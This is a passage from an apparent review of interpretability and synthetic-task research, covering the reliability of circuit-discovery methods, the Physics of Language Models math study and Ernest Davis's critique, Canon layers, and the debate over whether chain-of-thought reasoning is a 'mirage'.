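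The researchers looked at which answer each attention head and neuron favored. Most of those that did well were accurate for only one of the four answers. But one head in CodeLlama-7B was almost always right for all four, while the full model averaged 96%. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The model already contained reliable components, but less reliable ones had outweighed them. As with one-hot attention, an account of only the reliable components would make the model seem more accurate than it is.

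This test is much narrower than a Dyck language. It has one type of bracket and one template, so a model can succeed by recognizing how many function calls the line contains. Rai, Moran and colleagues also examined only the components' direct effects on the output, and they acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit of strengthening heads.

### Circuits that cover part of a task

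A circuit is also a simplified copy of a model, since researchers test it by disabling everything outside it. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) examined whether a model uses the same circuit throughout a task. He divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each addend, from one to eight. For each subtask, he measured how much disabling each of Gemma-2-2B's roughly 79,000 connections changed its performance. He counted two subtasks as using similar circuits if ranking the connections by this change gave a similar order for both.

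The subtasks fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers makes no difference to a sum. Swapping the lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The number of groups depends on how similar two rankings must be to be grouped together. A correlation cutoff of 0.4 gives one group, and a cutoff close to 1 gives 64. The link between the groups and accuracy is only a correlation.

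Sun found a similar problem with brackets in Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Parentheses don't change the answer in an expression such as "not (not True)", but the model used measurably different circuits with and without them, and adding them reduced its accuracy by 40%. But when an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, and using different circuits was associated with steadier accuracy.

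In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They used four tasks and three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). In one task, the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. Of 136 pairs of task versions, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7.

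Testing on more varied data may not reveal this. When the researchers mixed two tasks that rely on different circuits, the standard method returned one circuit that worked well on both. Most of its connections came from at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit that scores well on a varied dataset can therefore be a combination of two different mechanisms.

A circuit may also reproduce a model's correct answers but not its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on a standard task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". With the rest of the model disabled in one common way, four circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right. On the prompts it got wrong, they matched it only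 11.4% to 41.7% of the time, and because there were two names to choose from, this means they usually gave the right answer on those prompts.

Errors are often close calls that a small change can reverse, but a gap remained when the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers. Adding 63 combinations of head and position to the best-known circuit repaired much of the explanation, raising the circuit's agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts with almost no loss on correct answers.

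### Contradictory claims about one model

An analyst who has fixed the model and task must still choose how to score connections, what to replace disabled connections with, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, again on GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen standard. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved.

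Two combinations picked at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behavior came from many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in the late layers. Standardizing the measure of success, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

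Much of the contradiction comes from circuit size. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections pointed to the early layers, while most of the sparsest ones pointed to the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still pointed to different layers. The rate for random circuits was 38.2%, so the method does find something real about the model.

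Some of this ambiguity may be unavoidable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits and several algorithms fit the same behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the procedure used to find it as well as on the model, and notes that researchers seldom report the estimate's uncertainty.

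However, different circuits can have the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying repeated sequences, varying only how common the tokens were in the training text. The circuits contained different connections but worked about equally well on common and rare tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of their performance. The testing method also affected the results, since keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

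Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed on the same prompts, and his did so hardly more often than chance would predict. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the smallest circuits, because the third of his circuits with only ten connections were right only about half the time and so explain very little. But agreement was also close to chance among the large, accurate circuits, which must have made their few mistakes on different prompts. That fits what Zhang, Geng and colleagues found, that circuits for this task reproduce the model's successes much better than its errors. Copying repeated sequences may be a task with one dominant mechanism, in which case both results could be right. Mahale tested only one model on one task, and as of August 2026 he had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it.

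## Synthetic school mathematics and the dispute over what it shows

Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, by Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu, Yuanzhi Li and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2024), applies the controlled approach to school math word problems. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on computer-generated problems, and it learned to solve new ones with almost no unnecessary steps. They presented this as evidence about how language models do mathematics. Within a week, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024) that the experiments are "almost entirely irrelevant" to that question.

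### How the problems are generated

A program first picks a small hierarchy of things, such as schools, the classrooms in them and the backpacks in each classroom. It then decides at random which quantities depend on which others, writes one sentence for each from a fixed template, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. A short problem in this format might read:

> The number of each Film Studio's School Daypack equals 4. The number of each Central High's Film Studio equals 9 more than each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack. The number of each Riverview High's Film Studio equals 6. The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 11. How many Backpack does Central High have?

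All arithmetic in the solution is modulo 23.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio | given | 11 |
| Film studios at Central High | 9 + 11 | 20 |
| School daypacks in each film studio | given | 4 |
| All backpacks in each film studio | 11 + 4 | 15 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 20 × 15 = 300 = 13 × 23 + 1 | 1 |

Solving this problem takes five operations. The problem doesn't include the fact that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, so the model has to learn it from many other problems. The sentence about Riverview High is irrelevant, and the solutions in the training data always leave out irrelevant quantities. The model uses a chain of thought, writing out its solution one quantity at a time, but the training solutions don't include any explanation of how to choose the next quantity.

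The main model used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a newer way of encoding word positions. It had 12 layers and roughly 100 million parameters, and its training problems needed at most 15 operations. Davis could not find the size of the training set, but it can be calculated from an appendix to Part 2.1. Training took 100,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 768 tokens, or about 39 billion tokens of freshly generated problems. The researchers also made sure that no solution template (a solution stripped of its names and numbers) appeared in both the training and test problems.

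### What the model learned

A program checked every step of the model's solutions as well as the final answer. The model solved over 99% of new problems with 15 operations, 88.9% of those with 21 and 77.9% of those with 23. A second model, trained on problems with up to 21 operations, solved 96.0% of those with 28 and 84.3% of those with 32. (These are the best results from two training runs.)

Correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary quantities. To leave these out, the model has to work out what the question depends on before it computes anything, and it does so without writing the plan down. When Ye and colleagues replaced the question after generating a problem, which changes the mix of problems, the model computed some unnecessary quantities, about 0.4 per solution on the longest problems.

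Ye and colleagues used probes to look for the plan. They cut the text off after the question, appended the name of a quantity, and trained a probe to predict from the last layer whether the answer required that quantity. On problems with 21 operations, the probe was right 97.9% of the time. Another probe was given the names of two quantities before the question appeared and predicted whether one depended on the other. It was right about 99% of the time, even for quantities the answer did not require. Probes on an untrained network did worse. The researchers conclude that the model works out every dependency before the question appears, a skill they consider unnecessary for fitting the training data. They suggest this skill may be a "preliminary signal of where the G in AGI can come from" (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

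The timing is less certain than this suggests. The probe reads the activations after the model has processed the appended names, so the model could be working out the dependency only then, much as it would in response to a question. The researchers also did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the model uses this information.

The probes helped predict mistakes. On problems with 21 operations, the probe for whether a quantity was both needed and ready to compute was wrong less than 1% of the time overall, but 52% of the time for quantities where a solution first went wrong. About half of these errors therefore seem to begin in the planning.

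The number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. On problems with 28 operations, a 20-layer model solved 97.0%, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters solved 46.3%.

Part 2.1 is inconsistent about how far these results extend. The introduction makes no claim that they apply directly to models like GPT-4, but the abstract says the paper reveals "many hidden mechanisms by which language models solve mathematical questions". The authors' one-slide summary of *Physics of Language Models* for ICLR, which published the paper in 2025, presents the main findings as true of "LLMs" (large language models).

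Their only direct evidence about large models comes from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which they gave five worked examples and easier arithmetic, modulo 5. The two models were close to guessing from about 9 and 11 operations onward, with 30 problems at each length. The models' failed solutions included unnecessary quantities and quantities that could not yet be computed, the same mistakes the small model made. But these are the main planning errors such a problem allows, so almost any unreliable solver would make them.

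### Davis's objections

Davis first criticizes the language of the problems, which he justifiably calls gibberish. It includes phrases such as "each The Fresh Market's Ice Cream", and every sentence follows the same narrow template. Real school problems tell small stories that require common sense. In one of his examples, a farmer milks her cows twice a day and sells some of the milk. The reader has to understand that selling milk leaves her with less milk and more money, and that "twice a day" is not an instruction to double anything. To isolate the logic, Ye and colleagues deliberately removed the need for common sense. This is reasonable for studying logic, but the results cannot show how a model handles the rest of a word problem.

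Davis's second objection is to the use of arithmetic modulo 23, in which seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. The researchers chose this arithmetic to avoid mistakes with large numbers, but Davis points out that they could have assigned small, plausible values first and written the sentences to fit. Remainders also have no useful order, so the problems cannot involve "more than" or "at most" in the ordinary sense. The modular arithmetic makes the problems less like school mathematics, but it does not affect the findings about planning, because the quantities depend on one another in the same way under either arithmetic.

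Ye and colleagues call their data highly diverse because the problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates. Davis replies that this is few for 15 steps, because it amounts to a branching factor (the average number of choices at each step) of about 3.9. His calculation contains a slip. The branching factor is

$$(7\times 10^9)^{1/15} \approx 4.5,$$

and 3.9 is what 700 million templates would give. The correction hardly affects his argument, since 4.5 choices per step is still not many. His comparison with English is a bigger problem. He contrasts the 7 billion templates with more than $10^{50}$ meaningful English sentences of 15 words, but the template count leaves out all names, numbers and sentence orders. Each random number in a problem would multiply it by 23. The two sides also mean different things by diversity. There are too many templates for a model of this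 size to memorize, which is what the researchers wanted to establish, but the language is as monotonous as Davis says.

Davis is also unimpressed by the model's success on longer problems, because these differ from the training problems only in length. He compares this to training a classifier to tell cats from toasters and then testing it on dogs and blenders. He is right that the novelty is narrow, since the same program generated both sets, and the BERT model that learned logic problems showed how badly a model can do when the sampling method changes. But length is difficult for transformers. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) avoids emphasizing it in comparisons of network designs because success on longer inputs varies so much with the random seed. And BERT only had to answer true or false, so it could do well by counting rules. A model that must get every step of a 21-step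 solution right would gain much less from such cues.

He considers the probing result about needed quantities a mere consequence of the short solutions, because a model could not write the shortest solution without first working out which quantities are needed. But a model could write it without ever holding the complete list. At each step, it needs to find only one quantity that is both necessary and ready to compute, and it could do this by tracing back from the question every time, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing model does. The probes address whether the model holds the list but do not settle it.

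His objection to the claim about unnecessary skills is better. The model learned to predict every next token, including those of the problem itself, and knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. For example, if B depends on A, then A cannot depend on B, so a model that has read the first relation can rule out some continuations of later sentences. When the question comes last, working out dependencies early also prepares the model for whatever is asked. The skill is therefore less surprising than Ye and colleagues suggest.

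Davis also denies that Ye and colleagues have explained the model's mistakes, since knowing that an error arose during planning does not explain why the planning failed. He thinks the paper's qualifications make the finding about depth irrelevant to real language models. One important qualification is that a model that writes out its planning needs less depth. Reasoning models write out much of their planning, so the finding applies mainly to the part they leave unwritten. But it still has some relevance, since it agrees with what Xu and colleagues later found on star graphs, where pretrained models could search only a few steps ahead without writing anything down.

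Davis's most general objection is that the network is a transformer but not a language model. It never learned a language, only a few sentence patterns and a list of names. He argues that the training data shape a model's behavior at least as much as its architecture, so we can learn little about how GPT-2 works from another network with the same design.

Davis does accept the finding about shortest solutions, which he calls well supported, accurately stated and "rather interesting". He also grants that if this network can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too. This existence claim is the only inference from the small model to large ones that both sides endorse. Davis says he would not have written his critique if the paper had been presented as a study of arithmetic constraints modulo 23.

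### Why Allen-Zhu prefers artificial data

Part 2.1 gives two reasons for not starting with a pretrained model. One is the usual risk that its training text included the test problems. The other is that GSM8K, the standard collection of school problems at the time, had only about 7,500 training examples, too few to train a model from scratch. (Later researchers guarded against memorized answers by changing the names and numbers in real school problems.)

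Allen-Zhu makes a broader case in Part 4.1, which compares network designs. Natural text mixes many skills, so a low average loss may mean only that a model has memorized a lot. He reports that some designs reach a low loss early by memorizing quickly but still reason poorly. Benchmark scores are also noisy. When models have 1.3 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for university research, changing the random seed can shift a score by 2 to 4 points, while the designs being compared often differ by about 2.

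He also argues that failures of reasoning usually come from gaps in the training data. If a model sees one-step and three-step problems but none with two steps, whether it learns the three-step ones depends on luck. Someone who controls the data can fill that gap and see whether the failure disappears. With enough examples of a single skill, differences that would be hidden in natural data can become as large as 90% against 5%. Saparov and colleagues' search experiments support this argument, since their transformer succeeded or failed depending on how they balanced the training graphs.

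Part 4.1 trains all the designs on the same data for the same number of steps, so it treats a low score as showing that a design learns a skill slowly, not that it could never learn it.

### Canon layers, from artificial tasks to real text

Allen-Zhu used five artificial tasks to develop a component called a Canon layer, which mixes each token's activations with those of the three tokens before it:

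$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at position $t$, each $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An ordinary transformer needs an attention head to move information even one token along, as in the first step of the induction circuit. A Canon layer does this directly and adds very few parameters.

In one of the tasks, a model gets a shuffled list of links, such as C→A, D→B, A→D, and must name the item a certain number of links after another. For example, the item three links after C is B. The model has to answer without writing intermediate steps. In a version with distances of up to eight links, an ordinary transformer scored almost zero at four links, while one with Canon layers scored more than 50% at eight.

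The first test on natural text, in Part 4.1, was mostly inconclusive. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers for standard transformers could not be distinguished from noise. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and at least ten times as many tokens. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. The gain was 0.8 to 1.5 points. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving.

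Two predictions about linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory, also held. With Canon layers, a simple linear design came within 0.3 points of a more elaborate one at every size. Linear models were also worse than transformers at finding information in their input. Given five people's birth years scattered through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model recalled the requested year 68.2% of the time, while both transformers exceeded 97%. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this weakness, since linear models matched or beat the transformers on them.

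Part 4.1 reported that Canon layers never hurt performance, but in Part 4.2 they lowered the MMLU score of one linear model, Mamba2, by 2 to 3 points at the smallest size. The transformers with Canon layers also used a modified position encoding, so their gain cannot be attributed to the Canon layers alone. The same researcher designed the layers, the artificial tasks and the large-scale tests, which makes independent replication especially valuable.

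The prediction closest to reasoning was that transformers would learn to follow several links much faster than linear models, as they had on the artificial tasks. Real pretraining could not test this, because no model of either kind reliably answered even the two-hop question about birth years. Allen-Zhu takes this as an argument for artificial tasks, because they can measure a skill that real training runs are too small to produce. But it also means that nobody has confirmed the prediction on natural text.

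### Six small tasks and 500 language models

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, measured more systematically how results on artificial tasks relate to later performance. Their six tasks test whether a network can recall a value paired with a key (in three versions), copy selected tokens, compress a sequence into one token, and memorize fixed facts. They trained 21 small designs on these tasks, which takes minutes. They also trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on natural text.

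Across successive versions of the Hyena design, the average score on the artificial tasks correlated linearly with perplexity on natural text at every computing budget. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) Networks that alternate attention with other kinds of layer also scored better on the tasks. At scale, a mixture with 25% attention did better than pure attention or pure Hyena.

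The correlation was noisier across different families of design, where researchers choosing a design would most need it. Scores on the memorization task showed no relation to perplexity, possibly because the designs hardly differed on that task. To check a second family, Mamba, Poli and colleagues compared only two versions, too few to establish a correlation. The ranking of designs also changed considerably when the language models read individual bytes instead of larger tokens. Poli and colleagues predicted perplexity, which is closely tied to the average loss that Allen-Zhu considers a poor guide to reasoning. Their results show that artificial tasks can help predict how well a design models text, but not that they can predict how well it reasons.

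### Which conclusions hold up

Part 2.1 does show that a small transformer can learn to pick out the quantities a question requires and compute them in a workable order without being shown how to plan. The finding about depth also holds for networks trained on these problems, as long as they don't write out their planning.

The claim that language models solve word problems this way remains unsupported, and later work in the same series gives a reason to doubt it. In Part 4.2, models with up to 8 billion parameters struggled with two-hop questions. The model trained on artificial problems was about 80 times smaller than the largest of them, yet it planned solutions with much longer chains of dependencies. The training data probably account for much of this difference, as Davis had argued. Allen-Zhu now recommends adding reasoning examples to pretraining data early on, which would matter less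 if ordinary text already taught the skill reliably. GPT-5.4's results on star graphs show that larger models can do some unwritten planning, but nobody has established that they use the method Ye and colleagues describe.

The predictions about architecture have better support because they depend on fewer assumptions. A Canon layer is the same component in a small network and a large one, whereas the procedure a network learns depends on its training data. A ranking carries over as long as one design keeps its advantage, but an account of how models solve word problems carries over only if the internal steps are the same. Researchers can also test a ranking by training both designs at scale, although each run at 8 billion parameters costs about $100,000. Part 4.2 sums up its view of design as "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". By that standard, showing that a transformer can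 learn to plan from artificial problems leaves open what a language model learns from ordinary text.

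## Letter-shifting tasks and the claim that chain of thought is a mirage

Ye and colleagues' small transformer wrote out its calculations and solved problems longer than any in its training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a transformer write out its steps on a much simpler task. The transformer failed almost every test that differed from its training data, and they concluded that language models' chain of thought is a "brittle mirage". But transformers trained on more varied versions of a similar task do generalize, so the failure probably has more to do with the training data than with chain of thought.

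### Two operations on four letters

The task, DataAlchemy, applies two operations to four-letter strings. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. The other moves the first letter to the end of the string. A query consists of a string and two tags that name the operations to apply. The model writes the result of the first operation, then the tag of the remaining operation, then the answer. For the string WORD, the four possible queries work out as follows.

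| Operations | After the first | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shift, shift | JBEQ | WORD |
| shift, rotate | JBEQ | BEQJ |
| rotate, shift | ORDW | BEQJ |
| rotate, rotate | ORDW | RDWO |

The two operations commute, so their order does not affect the answer. Shifting twice moves each letter 26 places, which restores the original string. The four queries therefore have only three different answers, one of which is a copy of the input.

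The default model had four layers and about 68,000 parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained it from scratch on some of the four combinations and tested it on others, counting a response as correct only if the whole chain was right. These are the scores for shifting twice.

| Combinations in training | Score on "shift, shift" |
| --- | --- |
| shift, shift | 100% |
| the other three | 0.01% |
| shift, rotate | 0% |
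| rotate, rotate | 0% |

The second row is the most important, because the model knew both operations and only had to combine them in a new way. The researchers describe the third row as a test with a partly new operation, but the model had seen the shift in training. Only the last row involves an entirely new operation.

### One wrong rule

The model scored only 0.01%, but its errors were very regular. It got the first step right for every string. In an example in the paper, it also wrote the correct tag for the remaining operation, a second shift, but then rotated the string. In its training data, a rotation followed every initial shift, so a model that learned to rotate after an initial shift would have made no mistakes on that data.

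The few correct answers fit this explanation. Rotating and shifting have the same effect only when neighboring letters are 13 places apart in the alphabet, as in ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score. Zhao and colleagues also attribute such successes to coincidence.

A model trained only on "shift, rotate" and tested on "rotate, shift" got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. It had applied the operations in the order used in training, which gives the same answer. The paper calls this unfaithful reasoning, and it is good evidence that the model was not following the tags that name the operations. But every training query had the same two tags in the same order, so the model could learn the task without using them.

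The 0% on an entirely new operation is much less informative. If a model is trained only on rotations, the tag for a shift never appears in its training data and nothing in the query explains it, so a person would fail too. Lazić and colleagues found that transformers also have a specific problem with tokens that never occurred in training, which need not reflect on their ability to reason.

Zhao and colleagues later added a third operation that does not commute with rotation. They trained the model on three of the four two-step combinations of rotation and the new operation, then tested it on the fourth. It got 6.7% of chains right when the missing combination was rotating twice and 9.2% when it was applying the new operation twice. When the model was trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other, it got every step and every answer wrong. These results rule out commutation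 as the main cause of the failures, but each experiment used only two operations and at most three training combinations.

### Fine-tuning, length and format

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a few examples of the combinations it had failed on. It learned them quickly from a share of 0.015%, which is about 70 examples if the share is of all possible strings. Zhao and colleagues regard fine-tuning as a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems. But memorizing 70 examples would not help the model with hundreds of thousands of other strings, so it must have learned a rule that applies to them. For a new combination of known operations, the examples may mainly have shown the model which of two rules to use.

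After training on four-letter strings, the model also got none right with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, it answered with four. It did no better when the number of operations changed from two to one or three. When asked to shift AABD once, a model trained only to shift twice wrote several extra letters and then answered AABD, the result of shifting twice.

These are real failures, and a program that carried out the operations would not make them. But in each case the training data contained only one length, so the model never had to learn how long its answer should be. When Zhao and colleagues arranged the training text in a way that exposed the model to more varied lengths, it did better on new lengths.

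Another test used strings of familiar letters in new arrangements, and the model's score fell from 100% to zero. This result supports the researchers' case better than the tests with new symbols do, because the model had already seen every letter.

The researchers tested format by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the query. Replacing a letter or an operation tag can remove information that any solver would need, so the resulting errors are not surprising. Inserting a meaningless token hurt performance the most, even though it leaves all the information in place. Changes to tokens other than the letters and operation tags rarely mattered.

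### What the error bound implies

Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. In the revised paper, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test problems, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on a single problem. The distance $\Delta$ between the training and test distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

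The inequality sets an upper limit on the error. When $\Delta$ is small, it guarantees that the model will do almost as well on the test as in training. When $\Delta$ is large, the guarantee disappears, but the model may still do well. A model that carried out the operations would make no errors on any combination of them, and the inequality would still hold.

The bound is also vacuous for most of the tests above. When a model is trained on the other three combinations, its training data contains no query that asks for two shifts, so the training and test data do not overlap and $\Delta$ is 1. The right-hand side is then at least $2B$, but the loss is at most $B$ by definition. The bound is uninformative whenever $\Delta$ is at least one half.

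The fine-tuning result shows that this distance explains little. If the fine-tuning examples count as training data, a share of 0.015% lowers $\Delta$ from 1 to 0.99985. The bound is still uninformative, yet the model's performance changes dramatically.

The first version of the paper had a second theorem, that accuracy falls exponentially once a problem is novel enough. Its proof assumes that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, so it assumes the decline the theorem is supposed to establish.

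Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, derive a more useful bound by considering each step separately:

$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$ when all the earlier steps are correct, $T$ is the number of steps and $k$ is the number of tokens in each step. If the model does every step well, this limit is low even if the whole chain never occurred in training. But it does not guarantee that Zhao and colleagues' model would succeed, because the model's input at the second step still included the original query, and its training had not included a second shift after a first one. Whether a step counts as familiar depends on whether the model has learned to ignore the rest of the text.

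### Transformers that learned to combine operations

Two years earlier, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had reached nearly the opposite result in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. Their strings had six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Most of their functions replaced each symbol according to a fixed table, as the 13-place shift does. A query listed five functions to apply in order. Each of the five places had its own four functions to choose from, plus the identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, for a total of 21 functions and $5^5 = 3125$ combinations.

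They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to write out the string after every function. After training on 30 to 100 combinations, the model was almost perfect on all 3,125. Here too the training and test combinations barely overlapped, so $\Delta$ was large, but the model still succeeded.

Written steps were essential to this result. A model that had to give the answer directly failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 combinations. According to the researchers, this is because a model that writes its steps can use the same layers for each function in turn, while a model that answers directly needs copies of the functions in several layers. They also found that a one-layer transformer that succeeded by writing steps attended, at each step, to the tag of the next function to apply and to that function's input symbol. This is the general procedure that Zhao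 and colleagues' model failed to learn.

Written steps were unnecessary in one case. Ramesh and colleagues paired each of 25 functions that replace symbols, as a shift does, with each of 25 that rearrange positions, as a rotation does. A model trained on 250 of the 625 pairs could do all 625 without writing intermediate steps.

Their models also had limits. About four million combinations moved functions to places in the list where they had not occurred in training, and the models handled these only partly, even when the training data included some examples. A model trained on the 21 functions one at a time could not combine them at all.

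The opposite results most likely come from the number of training combinations. Zhao and colleagues trained their model on three of four combinations, or 75%, and it failed on the last one. Ramesh and colleagues trained their models on 1% to 3% of combinations, and the models succeeded on nearly all the rest. A model can fit three combinations perfectly by learning a separate rule for each, but with a hundred five-step combinations, learning each function once and applying the functions in order is much easier.

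Other differences seem less important. Ramesh and colleagues used a larger network, but their one-layer version also generalized. They scored each symbol of the final string separately, which is more lenient than requiring a perfect chain. But this cannot explain the gap, because about half of each answer was wrong when Zhao and colleagues tested their model on a new combination. A decisive experiment would add operations to DataAlchemy one at a time and keep everything else the same.

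Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, found something similar with a different task. They trained transformers with about a million parameters to find the most deeply nested bracket in a string and list the brackets that enclose it. Models trained on a single depth were almost always right at that depth and always wrong at others. When the training data covered many depths but left out a range in the middle, models that wrote out their steps got 98.0% right on the missing depths, compared with 80.5% for models that answered directly.

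With greater variety, the models that wrote steps got 66.7% right on strings nested more deeply than any in training. But on shallower strings that needed more steps than any training example, they got only 21.6% right, less than the models that answered directly. The evidence therefore supports what Zhao and colleagues say about longer chains better than what they say about new combinations.

In several studies, practice with single operations was not enough to teach a model to combine them. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) describes a model pretrained only on two separate operations. It scored 0% on the two combined, and reinforcement learning did not help unless the pretraining data included some combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning likewise improved a model's ability to chain problems together only if earlier training had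 included some chains.

### Objections about language, size and people

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke raises three objections to Zhao and colleagues' conclusions. He had already written about an Apple study that tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

Goedecke's first objection is that the task does not involve reasoning. Reasoning models write in human language, consider several approaches and change course with phrases such as "wait". DataAlchemy offers no choice of approach, so Goedecke calls it computation. This is a sound construct-validity objection to the paper's title. But most reasoning includes some steps that follow a fixed procedure, and if language models could not apply familiar procedures in new combinations, their reasoning would suffer.

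His second objection is that the model is too small. He puts it at about 600,000 parameters, roughly nine times the size the revised paper gives for the default model, and doubts that the results would hold for models with a billion or more. Size alone is a weak explanation for the model's failure, because small transformers in other studies did learn to combine operations. The small size is still a good reason not to assume that a large pretrained model would fail in the same way.

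Goedecke's last objection is that Zhao and colleagues never compare the model with people. They fault language models for relying on familiar templates and being distracted by irrelevant details, but he points out that people do both. He also argues that anyone who calls a model's reasoning fake should define real reasoning or measure how well people reason. This is a fair reply to the paper's general claims, but it is less persuasive against the central experiment, because a person who understood both operations could easily apply the shift twice.

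### Larger models on the same task

In the revised paper, Zhao and colleagues answer the objection about size. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, using two common designs, and report the same pattern in all of them. Larger models did better on familiar or nearly familiar problems but still failed as the tests became less like the training data.

The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter task. Both got 100% on familiar combinations. On new combinations of known operations, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored 0% when the operations were new. After training on queries with two operations, neither model could solve queries with one, and only Qwen solved any with three, succeeding 0.26% of the time. The researchers take these results as strong evidence of external validity and describe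 the experiment as a test of "real-world, pretrained LLMs".

This extends the result to other models, but the task is still DataAlchemy, and the models learned it from the same narrow kind of data. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a large model a rigid template. It does not test the chains of thought that language models write when they solve a mathematics problem or plan a program, which draw on far more varied training.

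More varied fine-tuning can also produce a very different outcome on a similar task. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, on five operations, including rotating, reversing and substituting symbols. They left one operation out of all the multi-step examples, so the model saw it only by itself. The model got 93.6% to 99.5% of three-step problems right, depending on which operation they had left out. On nine-step problems, longer than any in training, it got 66.7% to 87.1% right.

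Training Qwen3-4B on single steps alone still brought it to 91.8% on three-step problems, but only 22.3% on nine-step ones. By contrast, Ramesh and colleagues' models could not combine functions they had been trained on only separately. Pretraining may explain the difference, since ordinary text and code contain many multi-step procedures.

The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples, or about three million examples of very few combinations. Liang and colleagues' training sets contained at most about 5,000 problems. Long training on a narrow task may have overwritten some of the models' original flexibility, but neither study tested this.

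The evidence is narrower than the abstracts suggest. The first abstract describes chain of thought as a mirage that "vanishes when it is pushed beyond training distributions". In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) drop "vanishes" but keep "brittle mirage". Both abstracts mention that the experiments train "LLMs" from scratch, but a reader would hardly guess that these include a network with 68,000 parameters that has seen only four-letter strings. Both also present their conclusion as applying to chain-of-thought reasoning in general.

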